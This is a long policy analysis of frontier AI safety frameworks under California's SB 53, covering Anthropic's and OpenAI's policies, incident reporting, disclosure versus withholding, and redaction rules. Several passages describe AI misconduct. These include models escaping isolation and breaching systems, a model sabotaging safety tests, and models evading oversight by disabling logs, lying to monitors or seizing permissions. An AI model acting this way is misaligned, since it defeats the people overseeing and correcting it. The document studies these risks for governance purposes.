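### Risk before release

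A developer's staff use a model before its customers do, often with fewer restrictions and more access. They may connect it to the company's source code, internal messages and computing infrastructure. Anthropic's policy calls the resulting danger sabotage. A model in heavy use inside an AI company could interfere with the training of its successors, or with the evidence the company uses to judge their safety. For example, if it wrote part of the code for a safety test, it could introduce an error that hid a dangerous result.

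Models can also cause harm outside the company before release. The models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 included one that OpenAI had not yet released. Axios reported that Anthropic then found evidence of its own models breaching real systems during evaluations.

SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the developer assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". A model might do this by disabling logs of its actions, giving false answers to its monitors or obtaining unauthorized permissions. The law doesn't specify what oversight the developer must have. A company with weak monitoring could comply by describing it accurately, although it would also have to send the state summaries of any assessments of risk from internal use.

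Anthropic's policy gives more detail on when the company must report publicly on an internal model. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its released models and on internal models that could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than those in earlier reports. At a minimum, these include any model it deploys internally for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Anthropic must also publish an analysis within 30 days if it decides, in its own judgement, that an internal model's risks significantly exceed those it has publicly analysed.

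The policy's threshold for automated AI research is unusually detailed. Anthropic would consider it crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It would also consider it crossed if the rate of AI progress doubled, plausibly due in large part to automation, and the doubling seemed likely to lead to further acceleration. For example, if computing grows threefold in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, effective computing grows ninefold. Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold increase.

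The July 2026 revision clarified that Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed if AI tools greatly sped up research but other obstacles slowed it down by as much, leaving overall progress constant. Anthropic reasons that the trend might then continue. But people inside the company could by then be relying on models for most of the research, which is when sabotage would be hardest to notice. The separate rules on sabotage would have to address that risk.

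OpenAI changes its mix of protections as a model moves from research into use. In its November post on managing frontier risk, OpenAI said it relies most on isolation and monitoring during training, when it is least sure a model will behave as intended. It trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models look for ways out of that isolation. Once employees use a model for ordinary work, it needs wider access, so the company relies more on the model's behaviour and on controls in the surrounding system. OpenAI monitors all internal deployments in which a model can use tools.

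Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI relied too heavily on isolation. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported that the company had not been monitoring the model that escaped. OpenAI has since introduced monitoring that adds about 20% to the computing needed, and made it mandatory for its most capable training runs.

Isolation failed again on 20 September, when a model in training gained limited access to the internet. According to ITHome, a Chinese technology news site, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It has since built a central control that can halt research without relying on each project's own shutdown mechanism. The failure came after OpenAI had begun tightening its containment, which supports the company's argument for several layers of protection.

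### When something goes wrong

A framework must also describe how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. SB 53 defines these as any of the following:

- unauthorised access to, or modification or theft of, a model's weights that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
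- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

The last category excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it. Otherwise developers would have to report their own successful tests.

The first category leaves a large gap. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a frontier model and nobody was hurt, the theft alone would not be a critical safety incident. The state might hear of it only after someone had used the model to cause serious harm. In a June policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) recommended a definition that would cover unauthorised copying of the weights even if nobody was injured. That seems the more sensible rule for a law that makes weight security a separate item in every framework.

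Developers normally have 15 days to report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must notify an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. On the state's reporting form, developers give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a short description, and say whether it involved internal use.

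The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* puts more weight on preparation. It warns that relevant information may be scattered, overwritten or lost by the time a company learns of an incident, so developers need to keep records beforehand. The Code can also require a developer to reassess its framework after a near miss.

OpenAI and Anthropic both cover incident response in the frameworks they wrote for SB 53. OpenAI divides the process into detection and triage, investigation and response, and external reporting. During triage, the company first judges how serious an event is, and a mistake at that stage could prevent the later stages from happening.

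### Who decides and who can object

SB 53 requires companies to describe the internal governance practices that ensure they carry out their frameworks. It doesn't require a board vote, a safety officer or a right of veto. The EU Code asks developers to describe how they allocate responsibility for assessing and reducing risk. The main arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI are as follows.

| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI |
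|---|---|---|
| Who approves? | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, on the recommendation of the Safety Advisory Group |
| Who can object? | Staff, through internal feedback and anonymous reports of noncompliance | The Safety Advisory Group, by recommending against a decision |
| What reaches the board? | Risk Reports, the decisions taken and internal feedback; quarterly updates on noncompliance | Matters overseen by the board's Safety and Security Committee |

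Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is in charge of carrying out the policy. The officer and the chief executive make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether plans to develop or release a model can go ahead. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, in most cases after making the decision. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and can elect some of its directors and, over time, a majority.

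The board and the trust must approve the Risk Report themselves if Anthropic's case for proceeding relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger already posed by other companies' models. This is a useful check, since executives under commercial pressure could make that argument about almost any model. It doesn't apply if the executives conclude that the risk is low in absolute terms.

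Anthropic shares full, unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees. Employees can report noncompliance to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive who does not work under that officer, and there must also be a way for complaints about the officer to reach a board member. Anthropic promises protection from retaliation for people who report, and promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. About once a year, an outside firm reviews whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

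OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gives the Safety Advisory Group an advisory role and leaves the decision to the company's leadership. The November post says only that the company "may" review its determinations with the group, so it's unclear which ones it must take to the group. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI promised to take its completed review to both the group and the board committee.

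The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), an assessment by an advocacy group, found that company frameworks have "weak teeth" and sometimes lack clear decision authority. Anthropic's policy does identify two accountable people, but one of them is also responsible for the company's commercial success. Neither company gives a safety official the sole power to block a release.

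### Revising the rules

SB 53 requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year and update them "as appropriate". A developer that makes a material modification must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law does not define "material", set a standard for the justification or require anyone outside the company to approve the change. A developer could therefore relax a safeguard and release a model under the new rule before publishing the change or its justification.

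The EU Code requires a more thorough review. Each update needs a version number, a date and a changelog explaining what changed and why. A developer must assess its framework every 12 months after placing a model on the market, or sooner if it has reason to think that the framework is no longer adequate or that it is not following the framework. In the assessment, the developer must list any failures to follow the framework, give the reasons for them, and consider whether the framework will suit the models it expects to develop and use over the following year.

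Neither set of rules necessarily applies to a company's voluntary policy. In its post introducing the Frontier Compliance Framework, Anthropic wrote that SB 53 "ensures these commitments can't be abandoned quietly later". About two months later, it removed the central commitment from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which had remained voluntary. Anthropic announced the change and gave its reasons, but SB 53 presumably did not require it to.

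### Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0

Anthropic's original 2023 policy tied safeguards to levels of capability. It also committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance. This commitment did not depend on what other companies were doing, and it remained in the policy through the revisions of 2024 and 2025.

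Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced the earlier policy on 24 February. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The stricter safeguards are now mostly in the industry recommendations, which the company says it cannot commit to following alone. The policy also no longer defines future safety levels by fixed lists of controls. Under the policy, developers should instead make a strong argument that their systems are safe, using whatever controls and evidence support it.

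The revision added Risk Reports, which explain how Anthropic's models, their safeguards and the remaining dangers fit together, and why the company thinks the benefits justify the risks. An outside reviewer must examine these reports in some circumstances. The revision also added a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets public goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy. Anthropic hopes that publishing the goals will force its departments to cooperate on them, but it says they are not hard commitments, and it grades its own progress.

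Anthropic still commits to delaying a highly capable model, meaning one past the threshold for automated research, in two situations that depend on its competitors. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, though it may stop waiting once it no longer believes that it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will delay its own until it matches their safeguards.

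Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. It argued that if a careful developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose influence and the ability to do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It also said it could not specify in advance which tests or safeguards future models would need.

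The argument depends on what a pause would do. If competitors would continue, Anthropic might lose its position by stopping and do little to reduce the danger. But a public commitment to stop could put pressure on competitors, give regulators an example and show that a company can keep its safety limits when they become expensive. Anthropic had credited earlier versions of the policy with inspiring others. It gave up some of that pressure when it made its safeguards depend partly on those of its competitors.

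The conditions are also hard to meet. In a close race, Anthropic would rarely have clear evidence that nobody else was about to catch up, or strong evidence that every competitor was being careful. If several developers were close together and some were careless, neither commitment to delay would apply. Anthropic could still pause, as version 3.1 made explicit in April, but if it didn't, outsiders could no longer accuse it of breaking a promise.

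The Future of Life Institute recommended that Anthropic reverse part of the revision. A year earlier, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* had similarly criticised the company for dropping an early promise to define the next safety level before developing models at the current one. Anthropic had disclosed that change, but its version history page did not highlight it, and readers had to open a linked comparison of the texts to find it.

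Giving up a promise that Anthropic no longer expects to keep has some merit. The old policy could have led the company to interpret a threshold generously to avoid a pause. Under the new one, it has promised to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total risk. The public could learn more from that than from a claim that no threshold has been crossed, if the company is candid and someone outside can check its reasoning.

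Anthropic and OpenAI both make their safeguards depend on competitors. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another company releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that this does not increase the overall level of risk. OpenAI's exception responds to a release that has already happened, whereas Anthropic rewrote its general rule because of what competitors might do.

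Anthropic then revised the policy four more times in less than five months. It changed the definition of its research threshold in April and again in July, and revised its threshold for new weapons in May. Some of the other changes increased scrutiny, such as one in April that gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an external review of a Risk Report. Frequent revision can correct mistakes quickly, but it also means anyone checking Anthropic's conduct has to work out which version applied at the time.

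### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that largely dated from 2023. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that OpenAI was also strengthening its monitoring, introducing safeguards earlier in development and using more computing power to study how its models reason and act. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* asked whether the next version of the framework would make these emergency measures permanent requirements.

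As of early December, OpenAI appears to have changed its practices without publishing the new framework. It was still using the existing Critical level when it released GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November. The November post describes safety reviews between stages, stronger containment and wider monitoring, all of which go beyond the company's practices in July.

OpenAI will be able to relax the new practices more easily if they appear only in a blog post, because it could then drop them without giving the state or the public a reason. If they become part of the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI (2026) published in May, SB 53 will require the company to follow them and to justify any material change within 30 days.

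## Deciding what to publish: the case for disclosure and the case for withholding

A company that has settled its thresholds, safeguards and lines of authority still has to choose how much of them to publish. Almost nobody in the debate over SB 53 wanted companies to publish everything or nothing. In July 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprinted arguments from both sides in its analysis of an early draft of the bill. Senator Wiener's statement described companies publishing their frameworks "in redacted form to protect intellectual property". A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce accepted that companies would publish something, but objected to how much detail the draft required.

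### The case for disclosure

The California Report on Frontier AI Policy drew much of its argument from industries that knew more about their products than they admitted. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, while they paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. The report quotes one executive who wrote that "doubt is our product". Lawsuits eventually exposed the internal evidence, and the four largest companies settled in 1998 at an estimated cost of $200 billion to $240 billion over 25 years. ExxonMobil likewise called global warming projections uncertain or speculative in public, while its own researchers modelled warming with 63% to 83% accuracy.

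AI companies also know more about their models than outsiders do. The Secure AI Project, one of SB 53's sponsors, complained that the companies were managing catastrophic risks "without any requirement that they inform the public" about how they did it.

Publication lets outsiders find mistakes. A reader can question one of OpenAI's pass marks in biology because OpenAI disclosed that the mark came from only 12 experts. Publication also lets outsiders hold a company to its commitments. When Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, critics could quote the old policy to challenge the new one.

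Disclosure has informed legislation too. The committee's July analysis cited two model reports from spring 2025. Google had reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro passed an early warning threshold for cyberattacks, and OpenAI had written that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. The committee argued that a bill focused on testing procedures might reveal too little about what models can do, and Wiener agreed to require thresholds as well. A company might see this as a reason to withhold, since two firms' voluntary disclosures helped produce a legal duty.

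Bommasani and colleagues also expect disclosure to change how companies compete. If everyone can see and verify safety measures, a company that cuts corners will attract scrutiny, which they think could create a "race to the top". Companies also need this information about each other. Anthropic has promised to match its competitors' safeguards in some circumstances, which it can't do without knowing what they are.

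The evidence for these benefits is weaker than the argument for them. Bommasani and colleagues concede that the effects of transparency are often hard to measure because they are diffuse and indirect. The tobacco case also shows the limits of publication, since the companies published a lot and much of it was misleading. A duty to publish a summary might just have given them another document to stress uncertainty in. The California report therefore recommends independent verification alongside disclosure.

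### The case for withholding

The developers that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in 2024 agreed to be publicly transparent except where this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They also agreed to share more detail with trusted actors, including their home governments. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework similarly allows the company to redact or summarise test results and safeguards to protect safety or its intellectual property. In both cases the company decides whether the reasons for withholding outweigh the benefit of disclosure, and it bears the commercial cost of disclosure while the public gets most of the benefit.

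Trade associations also argued that disclosure could weaken security. The California Chamber of Commerce's coalition, which included TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association, objected to requiring developers to describe in detail how they protect their model weights. It compared this to a bank posting online a blueprint of its security cameras, its guards' protocols and how often it empties the vault. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group that opposed the bill outright, warned that attackers could exploit "disclosed model weaknesses or mitigation gaps" and that even the explanation a company must give for a redaction could expose a vulnerability.

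The coalition quoted the California report to support its position, as the sponsors had. Bommasani and colleagues had advised that companies could safely publish general details about risks, but should disclose specific vulnerabilities carefully and first warn those able to fix them.

The Chamber of Progress also argued that detailed reports would erode a developer's competitive edge, and the coalition feared that a company would feel bound to a safeguard it had described in public even after finding a better one. SB 53 largely addresses the coalition's concern by letting a company change its framework if it publishes the change and a justification. The competitive concern is harder to assess. A framework mostly describes tests, limits and procedures, which are worth less to a rival than training methods. But results on automated AI research could show competitors how fast a company is progressing,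 and a good safety classifier may have cost a lot to develop.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, lets its members share information without publishing it. In March 2025 it announced that they had agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. This can help one company fix a flaw that another has found. But it doesn't help the public judge the companies, and every member has an interest in keeping embarrassing findings inside the group.

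The associations got most of what they wanted on the level of detail. The July draft required developers to describe their protocols "in specific detail" and to explain how far outsiders could reproduce their assessments. The enacted law requires a developer to describe only how it "approaches" each of ten subjects, and reproducibility is not one of them. The coalition had also asked for a high-level summary of evaluations in place of a full transparency report, and the law requires summaries.

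### Security that does not depend on secrecy

The bank comparison conflicts with a long-standing principle in computer security. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should not require secrecy, and that its users should suffer no harm if the enemy obtained it. Only the key should be secret. The mathematician Claude Shannon later put the same idea as "the enemy knows the system".

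The principle works because a key is small and easy to replace. If a spy steals it, the users change it and keep the same machine, whereas one leak can ruin a system that depends on a secret design, and replacing that design may take years. Publishing a cipher also lets independent experts attack it before an enemy does, which is why banks and governments rely on published encryption standards.

Kerckhoffs's rule was about how to design a system, and he did not claim that publishing a weak system makes it strong. An engineer who has failed to follow the rule may have good reason to keep the design secret.

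Many AI safeguards are easier to defeat once attackers know how they work. A classifier that screens requests learns from examples to distinguish harmless requests from dangerous ones, and it gets some of them wrong. Someone who knows how it works can build a copy and practise against it without the company noticing. Unlike an encryption system, the classifier has no key that can be changed after an attack. Its developer may have to retrain it, with no guarantee that the new version will resist the next attack.

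Suppose that each attempt to get past a safeguard succeeds 1% of the time, and that the company bans an account after 30 suspicious requests. If the attempts are independent, an attacker has about a 26% chance of succeeding before the ban. If a published description of the safeguard raises each attempt's success rate to 5%, that chance rises to 79%.

Publishing a detailed account of one developer's weak points could also help people attack its competitors. Bommasani and colleagues cite research in which attacks developed against one language model also worked on many others.

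But the principle does carry over to some measures. A rule that nobody can copy the weights without a second person's approval still works when a thief knows about it, and so do hardware keys. Developers can also apply the principle to their tests by publishing the method and keeping the questions secret. The questions then serve as the key, and a leaked question is much easier to replace than a whole method of assessment.

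### Thresholds

The case for publishing is strongest for thresholds. The committee argued that outside experts could test a developer's models against its thresholds and check whether its reports were accurate. An attacker learns little from knowing that OpenAI adds safeguards when a model gives novices meaningful help with a known biological threat. An attacker with access to the model will find its answers far more useful than the threshold.

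Publication also lets readers see when a company changes a threshold. The Gemini 2.5 Pro model report defined the critical level for cyberattacks as one at which the model could cut an attacker's overall costs by "an order of magnitude or more". The levels in Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework contained no figure. The company may have had good reasons for the change, and readers could ask for them because both texts were public.

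The committee's argument is weaker when a threshold relies only on adjectives, as in "meaningful" help, because outsiders can't check the company's conclusion unless the company also publishes its working definition of the term.

There is a narrow exception in biology, where a threshold that named the laboratory steps at which novices usually fail could show someone what they need to learn. A company can avoid this by stating the level of help from a model in general terms and giving the list of steps only to people who need it to check the test.

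### Test methods and results

A published test stops being a good test if the model has been trained on the answers, as GPT-6 Astra may have been with part of ExploitBench. Companies gather training text from across the internet, so this can happen unintentionally. A company that wanted a reassuring result could also train its model specifically on the published questions.

The developer can still publish a great deal about a test without releasing the questions. A reader needs to know how many questions it had, who set the human comparison score, what tools the model had, how many attempts it got and how the scorers treated refusals. None of these details would let a model memorise an answer. OpenAI's Astra report gives many of them, including how refusals affected each biology score.

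In biology, the test questions themselves can be dangerous. A good troubleshooting question describes an experiment that went wrong, and its answer explains how to make the experiment work. A large set of such answers would be close to the practical guidance that OpenAI thinks novices lack. This gives the developer a second reason to keep the answers private, but neither reason justifies withholding the score.

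Publishing a score can warn people of a danger without giving them the means to do harm. The committee described a 2022 experiment in which researchers altered a drug-discovery AI system so that it rewarded toxicity instead of penalising it. In under six hours, the system generated 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents. That figure conveys the danger without identifying any molecule. But even this short account reveals the basic method, so a company can't assume a summary is harmless just because it leaves out the final product.

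The same distinction applies to tests of safeguards. An attacker can learn from the refusal rate OpenAI published for Astra that some attempts to get round its cyber restrictions worked, but any attacker would have guessed that. A list of the successful prompts would give attackers something they could use, so the developer should fix the weaknesses, and perhaps warn other companies, before publishing anything specific.

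A company's self-interest also gives it the most reason to withhold bad results. The July amendments to SB 53 would have required developers to tell the attorney general when a model first crossed one of their own thresholds, but the enacted definition of a critical safety incident does not include such crossings. The state can still learn of a crossing from a published model report or a confidential filing, but the company decides where it appears and how prominently.

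### Safeguard design and security controls

Withholding makes the most sense for the working details of safeguards. Attackers would benefit directly from knowing what examples a classifier was trained on, the score at which it blocks a request, or how many warnings a user gets before a ban. These details also change often, so a published account could soon mislead other readers.

Readers still need some account of the design, because "we use several layers of protection" could describe a strong system or a weak one. A company could state which misuse each layer is meant to stop, whether outsiders have tried to defeat it, how long they had and what would happen if it failed. It could also say whether the layers are likely to fail together. Two classifiers trained on the same data may miss the same attack, and a company can disclose that they share training data without disclosing what the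 data contains.

Software companies often resolve this problem with coordinated disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the vendor, gives it time to issue a fix and then publishes. Bommasani and colleagues want similar arrangements for AI, including ways to alert other companies that may have the same flaw. The delay may need to be longer than for ordinary software, because developers often can't tell whether they have removed a weakness or only blocked the examples they were shown.

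The bank comparison covers two different kinds of information about security controls. A burglar gains little from knowing that a vault needs two keys, but a lot from knowing which corridor the cameras miss. Anthropic's 2024 list of planned security measures mentioned the fake weights it would use as bait. The company evidently thought it could publish that list safely, but revealing which files were fake would have made the bait useless.

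Bommasani and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot tell whether leading developers use some standard protections for weights, such as detection of insider threats. Publication alone is an awkward fix, because a company that lists only the controls it has also reveals which ones it probably lacks. Similarly, if it names the kinds of attacker it can stop and leaves out foreign intelligence services, those services learn that it does not expect to stop them. But they probably assume that already, and the disclosure may be news to customers and legislators.

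### Staffing and decision records

Companies publish little about how many people carry out their safety work, and the security case for withholding this is weak. The number of people testing for biological risk would not help a foreign intelligence service choose whom to recruit or hack, though the names of engineers with access to the model weights would. Rivals could use the figure to infer a company's priorities, but the public could use it for the same purpose.

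Staffing and computing power also show whether a company is putting resources into what it promised. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control AI systems smarter than people. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing unnamed sources, that the team never received that share. OpenAI had published the pledge but no regular figures for the computing power it delivered, so outsiders had to rely on people willing to talk to a reporter.

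It is harder to decide whether to publish decision records, which show who approved a release, who objected and what evidence they had. These records would be the nearest equivalent to the internal documents in the tobacco litigation, and the best source for judging whether a company believed its own public statements. But if employees expected every memo to be published, some would stop writing down their doubts, and the records would become less useful to the company and to any investigator who later obtained them.

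A company can publish a decision and its reasons without publishing the discussion behind it. The July draft of SB 53 would have required roughly this for any release that would pose a catastrophic risk, with the developer publishing its reasoning, the process it followed and the limits of its assessments. The final law does not contain that requirement. The reasons a company gives voluntarily may be incomplete, and only someone who can read the internal record can tell. That is an argument for giving reviewers access to the record, whatever the company publishes.

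### Chemical plants and the reading rooms

The United States faced a similar dispute over chemical plants in 1999 and 2000. Under the Clean Air Act, about 15,000 facilities had to file accident prevention and response plans with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Each plan included a worst-case scenario, with an estimate of how far a toxic cloud or explosion might reach and how many people lived within that distance.

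The EPA had intended to put the plans online. Environmental groups argued that residents had a right to know what they lived beside and that publicity would push companies to use safer chemicals. The FBI and the chemical industry objected that a searchable national database would help terrorists find the plants where an attack could kill the most people. The agency agreed in 1998 to keep the scenarios off its website, but anyone could still request the whole database under the Freedom of Information Act and post it.

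In August 1999, Congress passed the Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act, which exempted the scenarios from information requests for a year and required the government to weigh the risks of publication against the benefits. The Justice Department concluded that posting the scenarios online would increase the risk of attack, while the EPA concluded that public access would probably reduce accidents.

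The resulting rule, issued in August 2000, set up at least 50 reading rooms across the country. Visitors had to show identification and sign in. They could take notes on the scenarios but not copy them. Each month, a person could read the scenarios for up to ten facilities anywhere in the country, plus all those in their own local emergency planning committee's area. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the EPA also took the less sensitive parts of the plans off its website.

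The compromise's limit on visits barely affected residents who wanted to know about a few nearby plants, but it would have slowed down a terrorist who wanted the whole list to choose a target. Residents could no longer read the scenarios at home, though, or easily compare plants across the country.

AI information doesn't divide as neatly. People who might suffer from a model's misuse live everywhere, so no local reader has a special claim to see the information. Reading rooms would also do little to protect a single dangerous detail, since a visitor could write down a successful attack on a safeguard in a few lines and use it the same day. They would suit information that is harmful mainly in bulk, such as large sets of test questions, or long documents that readers need to examine without distributing, such as decision records.

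### The White House's unpublished testing scheme

In 2026 the argument moved to a government document, the White House's framework for testing frontier models, which describes how officials review companies' systems before release. State laws on publishing developers' safety frameworks do not apply to it, but the dispute over it raises the same problem of separating criteria that the public can read from methods that might help an attacker.

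President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 in June. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* (De Mooy, 2026) describes a provision for a voluntary review, designed by a group led by the National Security Agency, in which companies give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before release. The government finished the framework by the beginning of August but did not publish it. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, neither the government nor the companies have to release the results or disclose who took part. OpenAI's Sam Altman volunteered that his company had submitted Astra and called the process "productive".

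Government officials had meanwhile told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, to stop publishing its assessments of models while officials carried out the order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The centre continued to test models internally.

A Semafor columnist partly defended the secrecy. He accepted that secret approval methods do not inspire confidence, and noted that the country does not test medicines or cars that way. But he argued that the review was mainly useful for giving the government early knowledge of cyber capabilities, which it would want to keep private anyway. He also doubted that officials had a mature safety standard to conceal, writing that "there isn't a ball to hide yet". If he is right, publishing the methods would reveal few secrets but would show how little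 the review can establish about safety.

Critics mostly accepted that some of the material should stay classified. *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, in Homeland Security Newswire, agreed that the government should not publish anything that would help with a cyberattack, but saw no reason to hide which models the scheme covers or the criteria for judging them. Evaluations are supposed to give the public a second opinion on a company's claims, which they cannot do if they are secret.

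De Mooy made the most practical proposal, which is to publish the criteria for which AI models need a government review but keep the methods of assessment classified. American export controls have worked this way for decades, with published technical limits that trigger a review, such as the length of an encryption key. She also wants a fixed maximum period for review, written reasons for each outcome, and annual government figures on how many models were reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended. A company could then predict whether its model needed a review, and an attacker would not learn how the testers probe it.

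De Mooy acknowledges that a company can get around a published limit on computing power by keeping its training just below the limit, or by adding capabilities afterwards with methods that use little computing power. She would therefore use the public limit only as a first screen and combine it with tests of what the model can do.

Secrecy can also favour particular companies. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that a coalition from the left and right wanted the document published and that open-source developers had largely missed the preview given to bigger firms. Large developers that know the rules can plan a release around them, while smaller ones have to guess. De Mooy raised a related concern that the government had not published how it chose the roughly 100 organisations with early access to models. In these cases withholding created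 the advantage, whereas the associations that opposed SB 53 had warned that disclosure would give one to competitors.

Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued on 1 September. The group argued that the executive branch was choosing which companies could release products, and which customers could use them, without oversight from Congress or the public (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The government describes participation as voluntary. The suit had produced 132 pages of records by mid-September, but according to Marcus they revealed the scheme only "very partly" (2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

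The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government then declined to produce the key documents, despite an agreement with the group in September. The government's letter of 30 October withheld all 30 records, totalling 60 pages, in full, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The framework is seven pages long, a draft executive order is another seven, and the remaining 46 pages are mostly emails telling AI companies which "trusted partners" could use a model before its release.

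The government cited national security as its reason for withholding the framework and the emails, warning that disclosure could cause "grave damage". For the emails it also cited commercial confidentiality, because it had drawn the partners from customer lists that companies submitted in confidence. It withheld the draft order under an exemption for legal advice and internal deliberation. That exemption rests on much the same concern about candour as a company's case for keeping its decision records private.

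The government also said it could not separate out any part of the 60 pages for release. That is hard to reconcile with the export-control precedent, at least for the framework. The framework is only seven pages long, which leaves little room for detailed test methods, and some of it presumably covers ordinary matters such as deadlines and who may take part. It could still contain a classified threshold, though, and only someone who has read it can say how much would remain after redaction. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions.

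## Making a redaction and justifying it

Unlike the federal government, which withheld its whole testing framework, a developer covered by SB 53 has to publish its framework, though it may remove passages if it gives reasons. Section 22757.12(f) of California's Business and Professions Code, as AGORA reproduces it, allows redactions "necessary to protect" the developer's trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or the national security of the United States, or to comply with federal or state law. The developer must "describe the character and justification of the redaction" in any version it publishes, "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction".

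The rule covers every document that a developer publishes to comply with that section, including model reports and the justifications for changing a framework. It applies to all frontier developers, even those too small to need a framework. It does not cover voluntary policies, so Anthropic could cut a paragraph from its Responsible Scaling Policy, or OpenAI from its Preparedness Framework, without having to explain the cut under California law.

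### The permitted grounds

The enacted redaction clause is considerably wider than Senator Wiener's description of an earlier draft. When he presented that draft at a committee hearing, he said companies could redact "to protect trade secrets", according to a transcript from CalMatters, a Californian news organisation.

SB 53 does not define a trade secret, so a court would presumably use the definition in California's general trade secrets law. That definition covers information that is valuable because others do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The method for training a safety classifier could easily qualify. Embarrassment alone would not make a bad test result a trade secret, though a company might argue that rivals would benefit from learning which approach had failed.

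The cybersecurity ground for redaction covers only the developer's own cybersecurity. A company that removed a supplier's name to protect the supplier would have to show that publishing the name would also expose the company's own systems, or else rely on the public safety ground.

Public safety is the vaguest ground for redaction. The statute sets no minimum for the scale or likelihood of harm. A developer could reasonably use this ground to redact a list of the laboratory steps at which novices fail, but could also try to redact almost anything else about a dangerous model.

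The national security ground covers only the security of the United States, so a threat to an ally would not count by itself. The developer can use this ground without a request from an official or a decision to classify the information. If the information is already classified, the developer can justify the redaction as complying with the law.

That ground covers only federal and state law. A confidentiality agreement with a supplier is a contract, so it would not justify a redaction on its own, and neither would a foreign privacy law. Employees' privacy is not a separate ground either, but a developer can usually protect it by giving job titles instead of names.

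### What "necessary" requires

The developer decides first whether a redaction is necessary, and nobody has to approve that decision before publication. But the statute permits redactions that "are necessary", not those that the developer considers necessary, so a court could decide that the developer was wrong.

No court appears to have interpreted SB 53's redaction clause yet, and it is hard to predict how strictly one would read "necessary". American courts have read the word loosely in other settings. In *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), the Supreme Court held that "necessary" in the Constitution's clause on the powers of Congress could mean useful rather than indispensable. That reading would make the word almost pointless in SB 53, because a company will find it useful to withhold most details that a critic might want.

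"Necessary" in SB 53 is more naturally read to mean that a redaction must protect something on the statutory list and that a smaller redaction would not be enough. Removing a figure that an employee has already given in a conference talk protects nothing. If blacking out one number would stop an attacker, blacking out the paragraph around it is unnecessary. The Freedom of Information Act expressly requires federal agencies to release any part of a record that they can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. SB 53 has no such provision, but "necessary" probably has a similar effect.

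A developer that honestly but mistakenly believes a redaction is necessary may still break the law. SB 53 excuses a misleading statement about catastrophic risk if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances, but this defence does not cover redactions. However, an attorney general would probably be reluctant to sue over a borderline redaction.

### How much the developer must explain

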